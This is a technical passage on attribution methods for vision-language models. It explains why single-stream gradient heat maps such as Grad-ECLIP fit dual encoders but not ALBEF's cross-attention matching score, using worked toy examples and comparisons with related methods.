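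For ALBEF, the corresponding test is to fix the caption and treat the matching score as a function of the image encoder's output vectors. Even one cross-attention layer isn't linear in these vectors, because they supply both the keys and the values. Doubling every image vector doubles the values, but it also doubles the query-key scores, which concentrates the softmax weights on fewer patches. After the first cross-attention layer, the queries also depend on the image.

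Methods that attribute a score to pairs of a patch and a word depend on the same separation. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, start from the part of the score that needs both inputs. With an image $a$, a caption $b$, a black image $r_a$ and a caption $r_b$ of padding tokens, this is

$$f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)-f(a,r_b)+f(r_a,r_b)$$

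An additive model would give zero. For a dual encoder with image vector $g(a)$ and text vector $h(b)$, the expression equals

$$\big(g(a)-g(r_a)\big)\cdot\big(h(b)-h(r_b)\big)$$

Moeller and colleagues can therefore work out how each patch affects the first bracket and how each word affects the second, and multiply the results. They note that this step requires the two encoders to be strictly independent. The four-term expression still measures the interaction in ALBEF's matching score, but it no longer splits into an image factor and a text factor.

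### An example with two patches

A toy model shows what a last-layer attribution can miss. It has one text token, two image patches, two cross-attention layers and, for simplicity, no residual connections. Every vector is a single number.

In layer 1 the token gives both patches equal weight. Their values are 2 and 0, so the output is 1. This output becomes the query for layer 2, where the patches have keys 0 and 2 and values 0 and 1. The query-key scores are 0 and 2, the softmax weights are 0.119 and 0.881, and the final score is

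$$0.119\times 0+0.881\times 1=0.881$$

Grad-ECLIP's formula on the last layer multiplies each patch's attention weight by its value and by the gradient of the score with respect to the output. That gradient is 1 here, and the formula gives patch 1 an attribution of 0 and patch 2 an attribution of 0.881. These add up to the score, so the result gives no sign that anything is missing. Patch 1's attribution would still be 0 with loosened attention weights, because its value in this layer is 0.

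If we set patch 1's layer-1 value to zero, layer 1 outputs 0, so the query in layer 2 is 0 and both query-key scores are 0. Both weights become 0.5, and the score falls from 0.881 to 0.5. Patch 1 contributes nothing to the content of the final output, but it determines how strongly the token attends to patch 2.

In the caption "the dog next to the red car", for example, the token for "dog" might attend to the car in an early layer, and that information might help it attend to the right dog in a later one. A last-layer map would then highlight the dog but not the car, although the match depended on both.

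The drop of 0.381 depends on both patches. If patch 2's last-layer value were zero, the score would be 0 with or without patch 1. All of patch 1's effect is therefore an interaction with patch 2, another part of the same image, and any single number for patch 1 depends on a rule for dividing such effects. Shapley values would give each patch half of the effect. Zero isn't a reasonable value for patch 1 under any rule based on what happens when the patch changes.

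The result also depends on how the patch is removed. Deleting patch 1 from the sequence leaves the softmax with only patch 2 to weight, and the score rises to 1. Patch 1 raises the score through layer 1 but lowers it by taking attention weight from patch 2 in layer 2. Zeroing its layer-1 value removes only the first effect.

A CLIP image encoder could fail in the same way, since its class token also builds up its query over several layers. The evidence that Grad-ECLIP finds important pixels in CLIP comes from deletion and insertion tests, not from the derivation, and those results don't show that the method works for a different model and score.

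### What constant attention weights leave out

In the example, patch 1 has influence only through the attention weights, which the last-layer formula treats as constants. Experiments are needed to determine how much this matters in a real network.

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) analyses attention with two input sequences, one for the queries and one for the keys and values, which covers cross-attention. It shows that treating the attention weights as constants disconnects the query sequence from the output, so that sequence gets zero credit. In self-attention, a token loses only part of its credit, because it also supplies a value. In ALBEF's cross-attention, the text supplies only the queries, so the words get no credit for directing attention to particular patches. They can still get credit through the text's own self-attention and residual connections, but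 the model compares words with patches in the query-key products, which the attribution leaves out when the weights are constants.

Ali and colleagues hold the weights constant on purpose. In their tests, mostly on text classifiers and networks for graphs, explanations computed this way did better than plain gradients multiplied by the input. So leaving out the weights can give a cleaner explanation of the rest of the computation. Edin, Christensen and colleagues object that leaving them out discards information that may be crucial (*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, 2025).

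For example, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, gave the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally". With the attention weights frozen, the explanation showed that the model had attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it attended there rather than to another word. They then broke down the query-key scores and found that the relevant heads were matching names of aunts and uncles. When they suppressed the feature for such names in the keys alone, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. They report that for many prompts, the reason a head attended where it did was the crux of the computation.

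The loss isn't always large. In experiments that replaced a model's whole internal state with the state from another input, *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that freezing the attention weights kept 0.90 of the effect. But when a learned procedure swapped only part of the state, the side effects ran largely through the attention weights. So the share that frozen weights miss depends on what the experimenter changes. These results don't come from ALBEF. The weights probably matter more for its matching score than for many other outputs, since ALBEF has to find the patches that fit a word before it can score the fit, but how much they matter would have to be measured.

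### Doesn't every smooth score have a linear approximation?

A defender of the gradient could reply that requiring linearity is too strict. ALBEF's matching score is a smooth, or nearly smooth, function of its inputs, and any smooth function is approximately linear for small enough changes. Taking the gradient through all six fusion layers, with the attention weights free to vary, includes the routes through words and queries.

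This is correct, and in the two-patch example it helps. As a function of patch 1's layer-1 value $x$, the score is

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

At $x=2$ the slope is 0.105, so multiplying the gradient by the value gives patch 1 an attribution of 0.21. That is better than zero, but the actual drop was 0.381. The slope describes the effect of a small change in the patch, but readers of a heat map usually want to know what would happen without the patch.

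The gap grows as attention becomes more concentrated. If patch 1's value were 6, it would push the weight on patch 2 to 0.998, where the curve is almost flat. The gradient-based attribution to patch 1 would then be only 0.015, although setting the patch's value to zero would lower the score by 0.498.

AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) found this failure in large language models. The paper uses gradients to estimate how much a model's output changes when one internal component takes the value it had on a different input, because running the model again for every component takes a lot of compute. On Pythia-12B, an open language model, the estimates ranked many influential queries and keys far too low, mostly where the replacement would have changed the attention weights a lot. The paper's fix is to recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after it. In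 the two-patch example, the weight on patch 2 falls from 0.881 to 0.5 and the score has a slope of 1 in that weight, so the fix correctly estimates a drop of 0.381.

Kramár and colleagues also found that estimates can be inaccurate when a component's direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. If the two nearly cancel, a small error in either can make the estimated total far too small. A patch in ALBEF has up to six direct routes to the class token and many indirect ones, so its effects could cancel in many ways.

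Images are also likely to bring out a problem that Edin and colleagues call attention self-repair. Suppose a dog covers forty patches with nearly the same value vectors. Lowering the query-key score of one of them moves its attention mostly to the other thirty-nine, and the output hardly changes. If $e_j$ is the query-key score of patch $j$, $a_j$ its attention weight and $g_j$ the gradient of the model's output with respect to that weight, then

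$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial e_j}=a_j\sum_{k\neq j}a_k\,(g_j-g_k)$$

When the heavily weighted patches all have similar $g$, the differences cancel and the gradient is close to zero for each of them. The dog patches may together determine where attention goes, but each seems to make no difference on its own. Edin and colleagues found self-repair in all the language models they tested. It is not known whether it is as common in ALBEF's cross-attention, but neighbouring patches of one object meet its conditions well.

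Gradient attribution can also count the same input twice. Edin and colleagues give the example of a product whose two factors, $4x$ and $5x$, both depend on one input. At $x=3$ the product is 180, and setting $x$ to zero reduces it by 180. The gradient multiplied by the input is 360, because it counts the input once for each factor. From ALBEF's second fusion layer onward, the query-key products have this form, because the image affects both the keys and, through the earlier layers, the queries.

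The table compares the results for the two-patch example. In the last row, a patch's keys and values are all zero, and layer 1 keeps its equal weights.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attribution | 0 | 0.881 |
| Gradient through both layers, times input | 0.210 | 1.091 |
| Drop in score when the patch is set to zero | 0.381 | 0.881 |

The full gradient attributes more than the entire score to patch 2, because it counts the patch once for its value and again for its key. It still ranks the two patches correctly, which may be good enough for a heat map that only has to show the most important region. But it isn't accurate enough to measure how much of the score a region accounts for, or to conclude that a faint region didn't matter.

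### Grad-ECLIP on the last cross-attention layer

Nothing prevents anyone from computing Grad-ECLIP's formula inside ALBEF. The natural place is the sixth and last cross-attention layer, with the log-odds as the score and the sum over heads from the discussion of CLIP:

$$H_i=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h a_i^h\,(w^h\cdot v_i^h)\Big)$$

This version keeps the heads separate, so it explains the unmodified ALBEF. By the identity in Cui and Fan's critique, $w^h\cdot v_i^h$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the attention weight $a_i^h$. The port therefore multiplies the class token's row of the cross-attention map by the score's gradient with respect to that row, with no need to handle the value vectors.

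The formula uses only the class token's row because the other rows can't affect the score in this layer. No self-attention follows the sixth cross-attention, so the image information added to the "frisbee" token there never reaches the class token, and the gradient for the "frisbee" row is exactly zero. Wall and colleagues warn that such gradients may vanish in later layers, and suggest taking the head weights from the class token's gradients while still displaying the chosen word's row of the map. In ALBEF's last layer, this would produce a plausible picture of attention that had no influence on the matching score. The port can therefore give only one map for the whole caption, not one for each word.

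The map this derivation gives covers only the class token's cross-attention to the image in the last of six layers. It leaves out the cross-attention in the five earlier layers and all the image information that reached the class token through the word tokens. It also treats the class token's final query as fixed, although that query already depends on the image through the five earlier layers. A bright patch is one that the class token drew on in the last layer and whose content raised the log-odds, but a blank patch may still have been decisive in an earlier layer.

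The patch terms don't add up to the score, for much the same reason as in CLIP. BERT, and with it ALBEF's multimodal encoder, normalises a token's vector right after each residual addition, so the input to the normalisation multiplied by its gradient sums to almost zero. Ali and colleagues describe this as a collapse of relevance. Here the input is the class token's running total plus the new cross-attention output, so the running total receives about as much credit as all the patches combined, but with the opposite sign. The patches can be compared with one another, but their sum isn't the image's share of the score.

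Summing the same product over every text token and all six layers, with each gradient backpropagated through the layers above, recovers some of the missing routes. In the two-patch example, patch 1 then gets an attribution of 0.21 and patch 2 gets 0.881. Patch 1's attribution is no longer zero because the gradient from layer 1 passes through the query of layer 2, but it is still little more than half of 0.381, the amount the score falls when patch 1 is removed.

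## Which models and which scores are affected

Single-stream attribution methods such as Grad-ECLIP can be applied to ALBEF's contrastive score but not to its matching score, so the name of a model isn't enough to tell whether such a method applies. In most cases, three questions are enough to decide. They are worded for explaining the image, and swapping "image" and "text" adapts them to explaining the words.

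1. Which number needs explaining? A search program might rank pictures by ALBEF's raw output for "matched", by the log-odds, or by the sum of the matching and contrastive scores. Each has its own gradient and so its own heat map.
2. Where does the text first enter the computation of that number? Some image encoders contain attention layers whose queries are learned vectors, the same for every input. Those layers don't count, because they bring in no text.
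3. At that point, does a single image vector remain, and is the score nearly linear in it while the text stays fixed?

Single-stream attribution is suitable when the image encoder reduces the image to one vector before it is combined with the text, and the score is nearly linear in that vector.

### Dual encoders

CLIP and Google's dual encoder SigLIP meet both conditions. SigLIP is trained to classify each image-text pair as matching or not, and its log-odds are $t\cos\theta+b$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors, and $t>0$ and $b$ are learned constants. Scaling and shifting the cosine this way doesn't change the shape of its heat map.

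SigLIP's image encoder ends in an attention layer where one learned query, rather than a class token, collects information from all the patches. Grad-ECLIP's formula can be applied to that layer. Zhao and colleagues applied it in much the same way to the convolutional version of CLIP, but they published example heat maps without deletion or insertion scores for that version, so a SigLIP map would need its own test.

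ColPali, a model for searching document pages, meets only one of the conditions. It keeps the query and the page apart until the end, but then compares every word vector $t_w$ with every patch vector $p_i$ and adds up each word's best match:

$$S=\sum_w\max_i\; t_w\cdot p_i$$

No single image vector remains. The score is still easy to divide, since each word's share comes from one patch vector.

### One-way cross-attention: ALBEF, BLIP and Flamingo

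In ALBEF's contrastive score, the image and text interact only in the final dot product, so Grad-ECLIP's image formula still applies, with ALBEF's linear map $g_v$ replacing CLIP's projection. The word formula cannot be used unchanged because it sums over eight text layers and ALBEF's text encoder has only six. That encoder also normalises after every addition, so the final vector is not a plain sum of what the layers added.

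A map of the contrastive score explains only the shortlist. If someone searches for "a dog catching a red frisbee", the map may show why a photograph with a blue frisbee ranked first on the shortlist, but not why the matching score then moved it down to twentieth.

BLIP, which Salesforce released in 2022, also has cross-attention and two scores. Zhao and colleagues show Grad-ECLIP heat maps for BLIP in the same passage where they rule out ALBEF, so whether BLIP is a counterexample depends on which score the maps explain. Its text network can run with the cross-attention layers switched off, which gives a text vector for a contrastive score, or with them switched on, which gives a matching score. When they are on, the text takes in image content from the first layer onward, so BLIP's matching score mixes text and image even earlier than ALBEF's does.

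Zhao and colleagues don't say which score they explained in the BLIP experiment. It was probably the contrastive score, because their derivation needs separate image and text vectors, and they group BLIP with models whose architecture resembles CLIP's. If so, the difference they draw between BLIP and ALBEF is actually a difference between scores, since Grad-ECLIP suits the contrastive score in both models but not the matching score.

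In their examples, the BLIP map for the caption "a dog is playing with a frisbee" gives more weight to the dog, while the CLIP map gives more to the frisbee. For "tench", a kind of fish, BLIP's map highlights the fins and CLIP's the body. If these maps explain the contrastive score, they are not evidence of what BLIP's matching score depends on. Salesforce's *Integrated-gradient for visual language tasks* demonstrates a different method on BLIP's matching model. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of inputs between a blank one and the real one, so it doesn't assume that the score is linear.

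DeepMind's Flamingo generates text, so the number to explain is the logit of the next word, which is the word's score before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. DeepMind inserted cross-attention layers between the layers of an existing language model, so the words take in image content at many depths. Before the image reaches those layers, a separate module condenses it into 64 visual tokens, none of which corresponds to a fixed place in the picture. Drawing a heat map over the image therefore also requires tracing the attribution from these tokens back through that module.

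### Two-way cross-attention and shared sequences

LXMERT and ViLBERT, both from 2019, have cross-attention from words to image and from image to words, so the image vectors also change with the caption. Both models start from regions picked out by an object detector rather than a grid of patches. If the detector misses something, no attribution method that works on those regions can give it credit.

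ViLBERT shows why it matters where the text enters. It computes its matching score from an image vector $h_{\text{img}}$ and a text vector $h_{\text{cls}}$:

$$s=\sum_c w_c\,h_{\text{img}}[c]\,h_{\text{cls}}[c]+b$$

This looks like CLIP's dot product with a weight on each channel, and it is exactly linear in $h_{\text{img}}$ when $h_{\text{cls}}$ is fixed. But fixing $h_{\text{cls}}$ leaves out part of the picture's effect, because the two vectors have already exchanged information over several layers, so changing the picture also changes $h_{\text{cls}}$.

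VisualBERT puts words and image regions into one sequence and applies ordinary self-attention to all of them, without separate cross-attention, so the two mix in the first layer. The class token's attention weights for words and regions come from the same softmax, so more weight on the words leaves less for the regions.

| Score | Where image and text first mix | Image side at that point | Single-stream attribution |
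|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP and SigLIP similarity | Final comparison | One vector | Suitable |
| ALBEF and BLIP contrastive score | Final comparison | One vector | Suitable |
| ALBEF matching score | First of six fusion layers | Class token and all patches | Unsuitable |
| BLIP matching score | First text layer | Class token and all patches | Unsuitable |
| Flamingo next-word logit | First inserted cross-attention layer | 64 visual tokens | Unsuitable |
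| LXMERT and ViLBERT matching score | First two-way layer | Detected regions | Unsuitable |
| VisualBERT matching score | First layer | Detected regions | Unsuitable |

### Current chat models

The vision-language textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes cross-attention inside a language model as the typical way to combine image and text. Many open models now place visual tokens in the language model's own sequence instead. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that accept pictures, and *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues, 2026) tested nine that accept video and sound. All fifteen use this design, including Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Audio-Visual Flamingo, although the original Flamingo used cross-attention.

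These samples can't show how rare cross-attention has become, because both teams designed their methods for models that process image and text tokens in a shared sequence. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision (2024) and Kyutai's MoshiVis (2025), a speech model that can discuss images, both have separate cross-attention layers. The developers of the leading closed models don't disclose enough for outsiders to tell whether those models use cross-attention.

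In chat models, unlike in VisualBERT, a token can usually attend only to earlier tokens. If the picture comes before the question, the image vectors don't depend on the question at any layer. Information then flows only from image to text, as in ALBEF, except that the image vectors keep changing from layer to layer. A user can also get a matching score from a chat model by asking whether a caption fits the picture and subtracting the logit for "no" from the logit for "yes". Single-stream attribution suits this score no better than it suits ALBEF's, because the image affects the score through many tokens and many layers.

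WISH, the method of Wahba and colleagues, draws a heat map for each generated word. It first looks for the attention heads that matter to the word. For every head, it estimates how much the word's logit would fall if the head could no longer attend to certain image tokens. To keep this cheap, it uses the logit obtained by applying the model's output layer directly to the vector at the head's own layer. Let $A_j$ be the attention that the position predicting the word pays to token $j$, $G_j$ the gradient of that logit with respect to $A_j$, and $\bar G=\sum_k A_kG_k$ the weighted mean gradient over all tokens, including text. For a set $R$ of blocked image tokens, the estimated fall is

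$$\Delta\approx\frac{\sum_{j\in R}A_j\,(G_j-\bar G)}{1-\sum_{j\in R}A_j}$$

Suppose a head gives two image tokens weights of 0.3 and 0.1 and gives the text 0.6, and the gradients are 2, 0 and 0.5. The attention-weighted mean gradient is 0.9, so blocking the first image token lowers the logit by about $0.3\times1.1/0.7=0.47$. Multiplying the weight by the gradient would give 0.6, because it ignores the attention that moves to the other tokens. WISH scores each head on the image tokens whose terms are positive and keeps the highest-scoring heads, up to the point where the scores level off. For the word "sheep" in one caption by LLaVA-1.5, it kept 71 of 1,024 heads.

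WISH filters isolated spots out of the positive gradients $G_j$ of the selected heads, then combines the gradients into a heat map. $G_j$ corresponds to Grad-ECLIP's $w\cdot v_i$ by Cui and Fan's identity, but WISH takes $G_j$ from heads at many depths.

Wahba and colleagues compared WISH with two recent attribution methods for generated words, TAM and DEX-AR. TAM uses the last layer's activations, while DEX-AR combines attention gradients from all layers and heads. WISH beat both methods in 40 of 48 comparisons, which covered six models, four datasets, and the deletion and insertion tests. It did worst when GLM-4.6V answered questions about pictures. There, even an adapted Grad-CAM had a better deletion score, 1.32 against 1.11 for WISH (higher is better in this version of the test).

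They also blocked the selected heads from attending to the image. On MS COCO captions, this lowered the log-probability of object words by an average of 0.53 to 1.75, depending on the model, which amounts to cutting a word's probability to between 59% and 17% of its former value. Blocking random sets of equally many heads changed the log-probability by at most 0.04. Choosing heads by DEX-AR's weights had 66% of WISH's effect, and no other rule exceeded 37%, including choosing the heads that attended most to the correct object. The test favours WISH because WISH selects heads by estimating the effect of nearly the same intervention. Still, the poor result for attention agrees with *Generic Attention Model Explainability for Interpreting Bi Modal and Encoder Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, 2021), which objects to attention maps because queries and keys alone can't capture what a head computes.

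Word maps from a chat model also need careful reading, because a map can show evidence for a word that hasn't appeared yet. In "a horse", the WISH map for "a" highlights the horse. Wahba and colleagues tested this on 2,984 nouns. A noun's probability fell more when they hid the region highlighted for the article or similar word that introduces it than when they hid the regions highlighted for other such words in the caption.

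Cascone and colleagues divide a word's logit among video, sound, prompt and the words already generated. Their method, MALT, works backwards from the logit and gives each earlier position $p$ a signed contribution in every layer:

$$c(p)=\sum_h a_p^h\,(r^h\cdot v_p^h)$$

Here $a_p^h$ is the attention weight in head $h$, $v_p^h$ is the value vector, and $r^h$ is the direction in which the head's output raises the logit. This term has the same form as Grad-ECLIP's patch term with all the heads kept. MALT differs in that it sums the term over all the layers, keeps negative values, and gets $r^h$ from rules chosen so that the parts add up to the logit. Together with terms for biases and other leftovers, the contributions reconstructed 74,771 logits with an average error of 0.11%.

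Attributions that sum exactly to the logit can still leave much of it unexplained. In the six models whose value vectors include a learned constant, 38% to 88% of the logit came from these constants and the tokens before the video and sound. MALT also treats the attention weights as fixed and credits the position where the content was last read. If an earlier word in the caption carries information from the video, MALT credits the word, so it doesn't solve the problem of indirect routes in ALBEF.

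The best evidence for MALT comes from a test in which Cascone and colleagues swapped the soundtracks of videos, so they knew whether each event was in the video or the sound. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, words for events that were only heard got an average of 5.90 logit units from sound and 0.00 from video. Words for events that were only seen got 0.19 from sound and 8.32 from video. In all six models that mentioned enough heard events to judge, sound contributed more than video to the words for those events.

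Replacing the video with black frames gave a less tidy result. For words naming the source of a sound, such as "baby", the video's contribution in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B fell by 7.02 units, but the logit fell by only 3.30, less than half as much, because the model relied more on its other inputs. The contribution from sound rose by 3.17 and that from earlier words by 1.36.

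## Weighting cross-attention maps by their gradients

ALBEF's cross-attention maps link text tokens to image patches, so they are a natural starting point for explaining the matching score. When Li and colleagues introduced the model, they did this by weighting each map by the gradient of the score, which keeps the attention that raises the score and removes the rest. The calculation takes one forward pass and one backward pass, and it doesn't modify the model.

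### The calculation

Take a caption of ten tokens and a picture of 384 by 384 pixels.

1. Run ALBEF on the pair and store the cross-attention map of one fusion layer. Each of the layer's 12 heads has its own 10-by-577 table.
2. Compute the gradient of the matching score with respect to every entry in these tables.
3. Set the negative gradients to zero and multiply each attention weight by its gradient.
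4. Average the products over the heads and the text tokens.
5. Drop the column for the image's class token, arrange the other 576 numbers in a 24-by-24 grid, and stretch the grid over the picture.

With $s$ for the score, $A^h_{ji}$ for the attention that token $j$ pays to patch $i$ in head $h$, $H$ heads and $M$ tokens, the attribution of patch $i$ is

$$R_i=\frac{1}{HM}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{M}A^h_{ji}\,\max\Big(0,\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^h_{ji}}\Big)$$

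Li and colleagues took the map from the third of the six fusion layers. They describe the procedure in words, so the formula here follows the one in Plug-and-Play VQA, a 2022 question-answering system from an overlapping team. That system sums over the tokens, whereas ALBEF averages over them, which only changes the scale.

The gradient for a patch measures how much the patch's value vector would raise the score if the token drew on it more, by the identity in Cui and Fan's critique of Grad-ECLIP. The product of attention weight and gradient therefore depends on how much content a token takes from a patch and how that content affects the score. The gradient also runs back through all the later layers, so the red car can appear on the map if its content helps the "dog" token attend to the right dog two layers later.

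A map from the third layer still omits the information the text tokens receive from the image in the other five layers. It also doesn't explain why the third layer attended to particular image regions, because the calculation stops at the attention weights instead of continuing back to the queries and keys that produced them.

### What raw attention misses

A simpler option is to skip the gradients and plot the attention weights themselves. The best measurements of what this loses come from speech models. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied models that transcribe or translate recordings, in which the text decoder uses cross-attention to draw on the encoded audio. Developers often use the attention weights to work out when each word was spoken, assuming that the weights show which sounds the word came from.

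Papi and colleagues tested this by masking random parts of each recording's spectrogram 20,000 times and measuring how much the model's prediction for each word changed. They then correlated these importance values with the attention weights. In an English transcription model with six decoder layers, averaging attention over heads gave a correlation that rose from 0.111 in the first layer to 0.588 in the last. No single head had a correlation above 0.521. In two larger models that handle English and Italian, averaging over all heads and layers gave correlations between 0.485 and 0.633.

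Some of the disagreement arises because the encoder mixes information across time, so each output vector describes more than one moment. To remove this effect, the team masked the encoder's output vectors instead of the recording. The correlations rose, but only to between 0.519 and 0.752. ALBEF's image encoder similarly mixes information across patches over 12 layers, so even a perfect account of how the text uses the patch vectors would not fully explain how it uses the picture.

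The "half" in the title treats a correlation of about 0.5 as half of the relevance. The usual measure of shared variation is the square of the correlation, which is 24% to 40% for the recording and 27% to 57% for the encoder's output. By this measure, raw attention does worse than the title suggests.

A deletion test gave the same ranking. When Papi and colleagues removed the most important stretches of sound first, attention scored 41.2 and the masking-based values scored 52.9 at the same time resolution (higher is better). The test somewhat favours values that come from masking. Masking was also slow, taking about 27 hours for the English model on test data that the model transcribes in about two and a half minutes.

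These experiments used attention without gradients, so they don't show how much of the gap gradients would close. Gradients should bring some improvement in ALBEF, because an attention weight has no sign and doesn't depend on the value vector. A patch that counts strongly against a match can therefore have the same weight as one that counts for it.

### Pooled gradients and separate gradients

The name "Grad-CAM" leaves it unclear how to apply the gradients. The original method for convolutional networks averages them over all positions to get one weight per feature map. Carried over to cross-attention, with each head in the role of a feature map and $N$ patches, this gives

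$$\alpha^h_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^h_{ji}},\qquad P_{ji}=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h\alpha^h_j\,A^h_{ji}\Big)$$

Wall and colleagues use this pooled form in their general formulas for cross-attention, but they classify ALBEF among the methods that multiply each attention weight by its own gradient. So anyone who implements "Grad-CAM on cross-attention" from those formulas will get different maps from ALBEF's.

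The two-patch example shows how large the difference can be. In the first layer, both attention weights are 0.5, and the gradients of the score with respect to them are 0.42 and 0. In the second layer, the weights are 0.119 and 0.881, and the gradients are 0 and 1.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, separate gradients | 0.210 | 0 |
| Layer 1, pooled gradients | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Layer 2, separate gradients | 0 | 0.881 |
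| Layer 2, pooled gradients | 0.060 | 0.440 |
| Drop in score when the patch is set to zero | 0.381 | 0.881 |

In layer 1, pooling gives the patches equal attributions, although patch 2 passes nothing on in that layer. With one head and one token, a pooled map is either blank or the raw attention map multiplied by a constant. With 12 heads, it is a weighted blend of 12 raw maps, so the gradients affect how much each head counts but not the relative weights of the patches within a head.

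Pooling the gradients makes more sense in a convolutional network, where each feature map records a single learned feature. An attention head passes on different content from each patch, and some of it may raise the score while the rest lowers it.

The result also depends on how negative values are handled. If one patch has a product of 0.3 in one head and −0.3 in another, setting negatives to zero before averaging gives 0.15, while doing so after averaging gives 0. Plug-and-Play VQA sets them to zero before averaging. The formula that Wall and colleagues report for a 2025 detector of camouflaged objects keeps negative values.

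Zero is also a somewhat arbitrary cut-off. The attention weights in a row sum to one, so a token can attend more to one patch only by attending less to others, and the effect on the score depends on the differences between their gradients. If three patches have gradients of 3, 2 and 1, all three stay on the map. Subtracting 4 from each gives −1, −2 and −3, which leaves the map blank, yet any small shift of attention would still change the score by the same amount. The learned constant in BERT's value vectors shifts all the gradients in a row equally, whatever the image contains. WISH's rule for selecting heads avoids the problem by subtracting the attention-weighted mean gradient. ALBEF's maps have no such correction, so the content of a blank region may have lowered the score, or may have raised it less than the content elsewhere did.

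### Grounding results

Li and colleagues tested the maps on visual grounding, the task of finding the part of an image that a phrase refers to. They used RefCOCO+, a set of 141,564 phrases for 19,992 photographs. They fine-tuned ALBEF on the images and phrases, without the objects' locations. An object detector then proposed boxes, which they ranked using the heat map. The table gives the percentage of phrases for which the top-ranked box was correct. Test A contains people and test B contains other objects.

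| Method | Validation | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARN (2019) | 32.78 | 34.35 | 32.13 |
| CCL (2020) | 34.29 | 36.91 | 33.56 |
| ALBEF, contrastive score | 51.58 | 60.09 | 40.19 |
| ALBEF, matching score | 58.46 | 65.89 | 46.25 |

ARN and CCL, two earlier methods, also trained without boxes but used weaker text encoders. The figures are from 2021. For attribution, the comparison between the last two rows matters more than the lead over older systems. The matching score's maps did better by about six to seven points on every split. Li and colleagues attribute this to the multimodal encoder, which they say better models how image and text relate, and they show maps that reflect details such as "larger" and "curled".

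That explanation is plausible, but the two rows also use maps from different layers. The maps for the contrastive score came from the class token's self-attention in the image encoder's last layer, while those for the matching score came from the cross-attention layer that did best on the validation set. The paper reports no similar search through the image encoder's layers, so part of the gap may be due to the choice of layer.

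ALBEF's pre-training data also included the validation and test photographs. This is unlikely to explain the gap between the two kinds of map, because both come from a model pre-trained on the same photographs. Li and colleagues expected little effect because these photographs were a tiny share of the 14 million images, but pre-training went through the data 30 times, so their small share doesn't rule out an effect.

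Some later researchers combined the maps with better object detectors, and others fine-tuned ALBEF so that its heat maps fell inside regions that people had marked. After this fine-tuning, accurate grounding is no longer good evidence of what the original model relied on, because the training directly optimizes the heat maps to fall inside those regions.

IteRPrimE, a 2025 method for outlining the object that a phrase describes, changes step 4 of the calculation. Wall and colleagues report that it gives more weight to the main words because its developers objected that averaging treats every word equally. This objection is only partly right for ALBEF's maps, because a word whose attention barely affects the score has small gradients and adds little to the average. Extra weight on the main noun may well help to find the object, but it makes the map a worse explanation of the matching score.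 If the score depended mostly on the word "grass", a map that emphasises "dog" would hide this.

### Maps for single words

Wall and colleagues point out that only the attention map and the image vectors entering a cross-attention layer have an entry for every patch inside that layer.

The image vectors $x_i$ can also yield a heat map, by multiplying each vector by its gradient and summing over the channels:

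$$\sum_c x_{ic}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_{ic}}$$

All six of ALBEF's fusion layers use the same image vectors, so this sum covers all six layers. The same calculation earlier gave 0.210 and 1.091 for the two patches, and it produces one map for the whole caption.

The attention map has a row for each text token as well as a column for each patch. Leaving out the average over tokens therefore gives a separate map for each word:

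$$R_{ji}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_h A^h_{ji}\,\max\Big(0,\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^h_{ji}}\Big)$$

Li and colleagues show such maps for objects, attributes, actions and relationships. The score is still for the whole caption, so the map for "frisbee" shows the patches that raised the full sentence's match with the image through the "frisbee" token. These may differ from the patches that would support the word alone.

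A faint word map is hard to interpret because the word may still have been essential. For example, the class token may take in information about "frisbee" from the text and then attend to the frisbee's image patches. Those patches then appear in the class token's row, and the "frisbee" row may be nearly empty.

Word maps also get weaker in the later layers, because fewer self-attention steps remain to pass image information from a word to the class token. In the last layer, only the class token's row has nonzero gradients, so averaging the maps of ten tokens gives the class token's map divided by ten.

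Wall and colleagues computed a map for every word and every cross-attention layer in BLIP, using the model's raw output for "matched" as the score. The middle layers tended to give the most compact maps, while maps from later layers became diffuse or vanished for every token except the class token.

Their alternative for late layers takes the head weights from the class token's row and applies them to the word's row:

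$$\hat\alpha^h=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^h_{1i}},\qquad \hat P_{ji}=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h\hat\alpha^h\,A^h_{ji}\Big)$$

Here token 1 is the class token. The result can be useful for studying the heads, but it isn't an attribution for the word, because the word's own attention may not have affected the score.

### Choosing a layer

In the two-patch example, the explanation depends entirely on the choice of layer. With separate gradients, the first layer's map contains only patch 1 and the second layer's map contains only patch 2, so neither shows that the score depended on both.

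Rescaling heat maps for display makes this worse. Software typically subtracts each map's lowest value and divides by its range, so that every map runs from 0 to 1. The brightest patch is then 1 in both layers, and the fourfold difference between 0.21 and 0.88 disappears. For the same reason, viewers can't compare the brightness of two captions' maps unless the maps share a scale.

Li and colleagues chose the third layer, which they describe as specialised in grounding, because it gave the highest grounding accuracy on RefCOCO+'s validation set. This is a sensible way to choose a layer for finding objects, since there were only six options and the test data were separate. However, it means that box annotations played a small part in a method trained without them.

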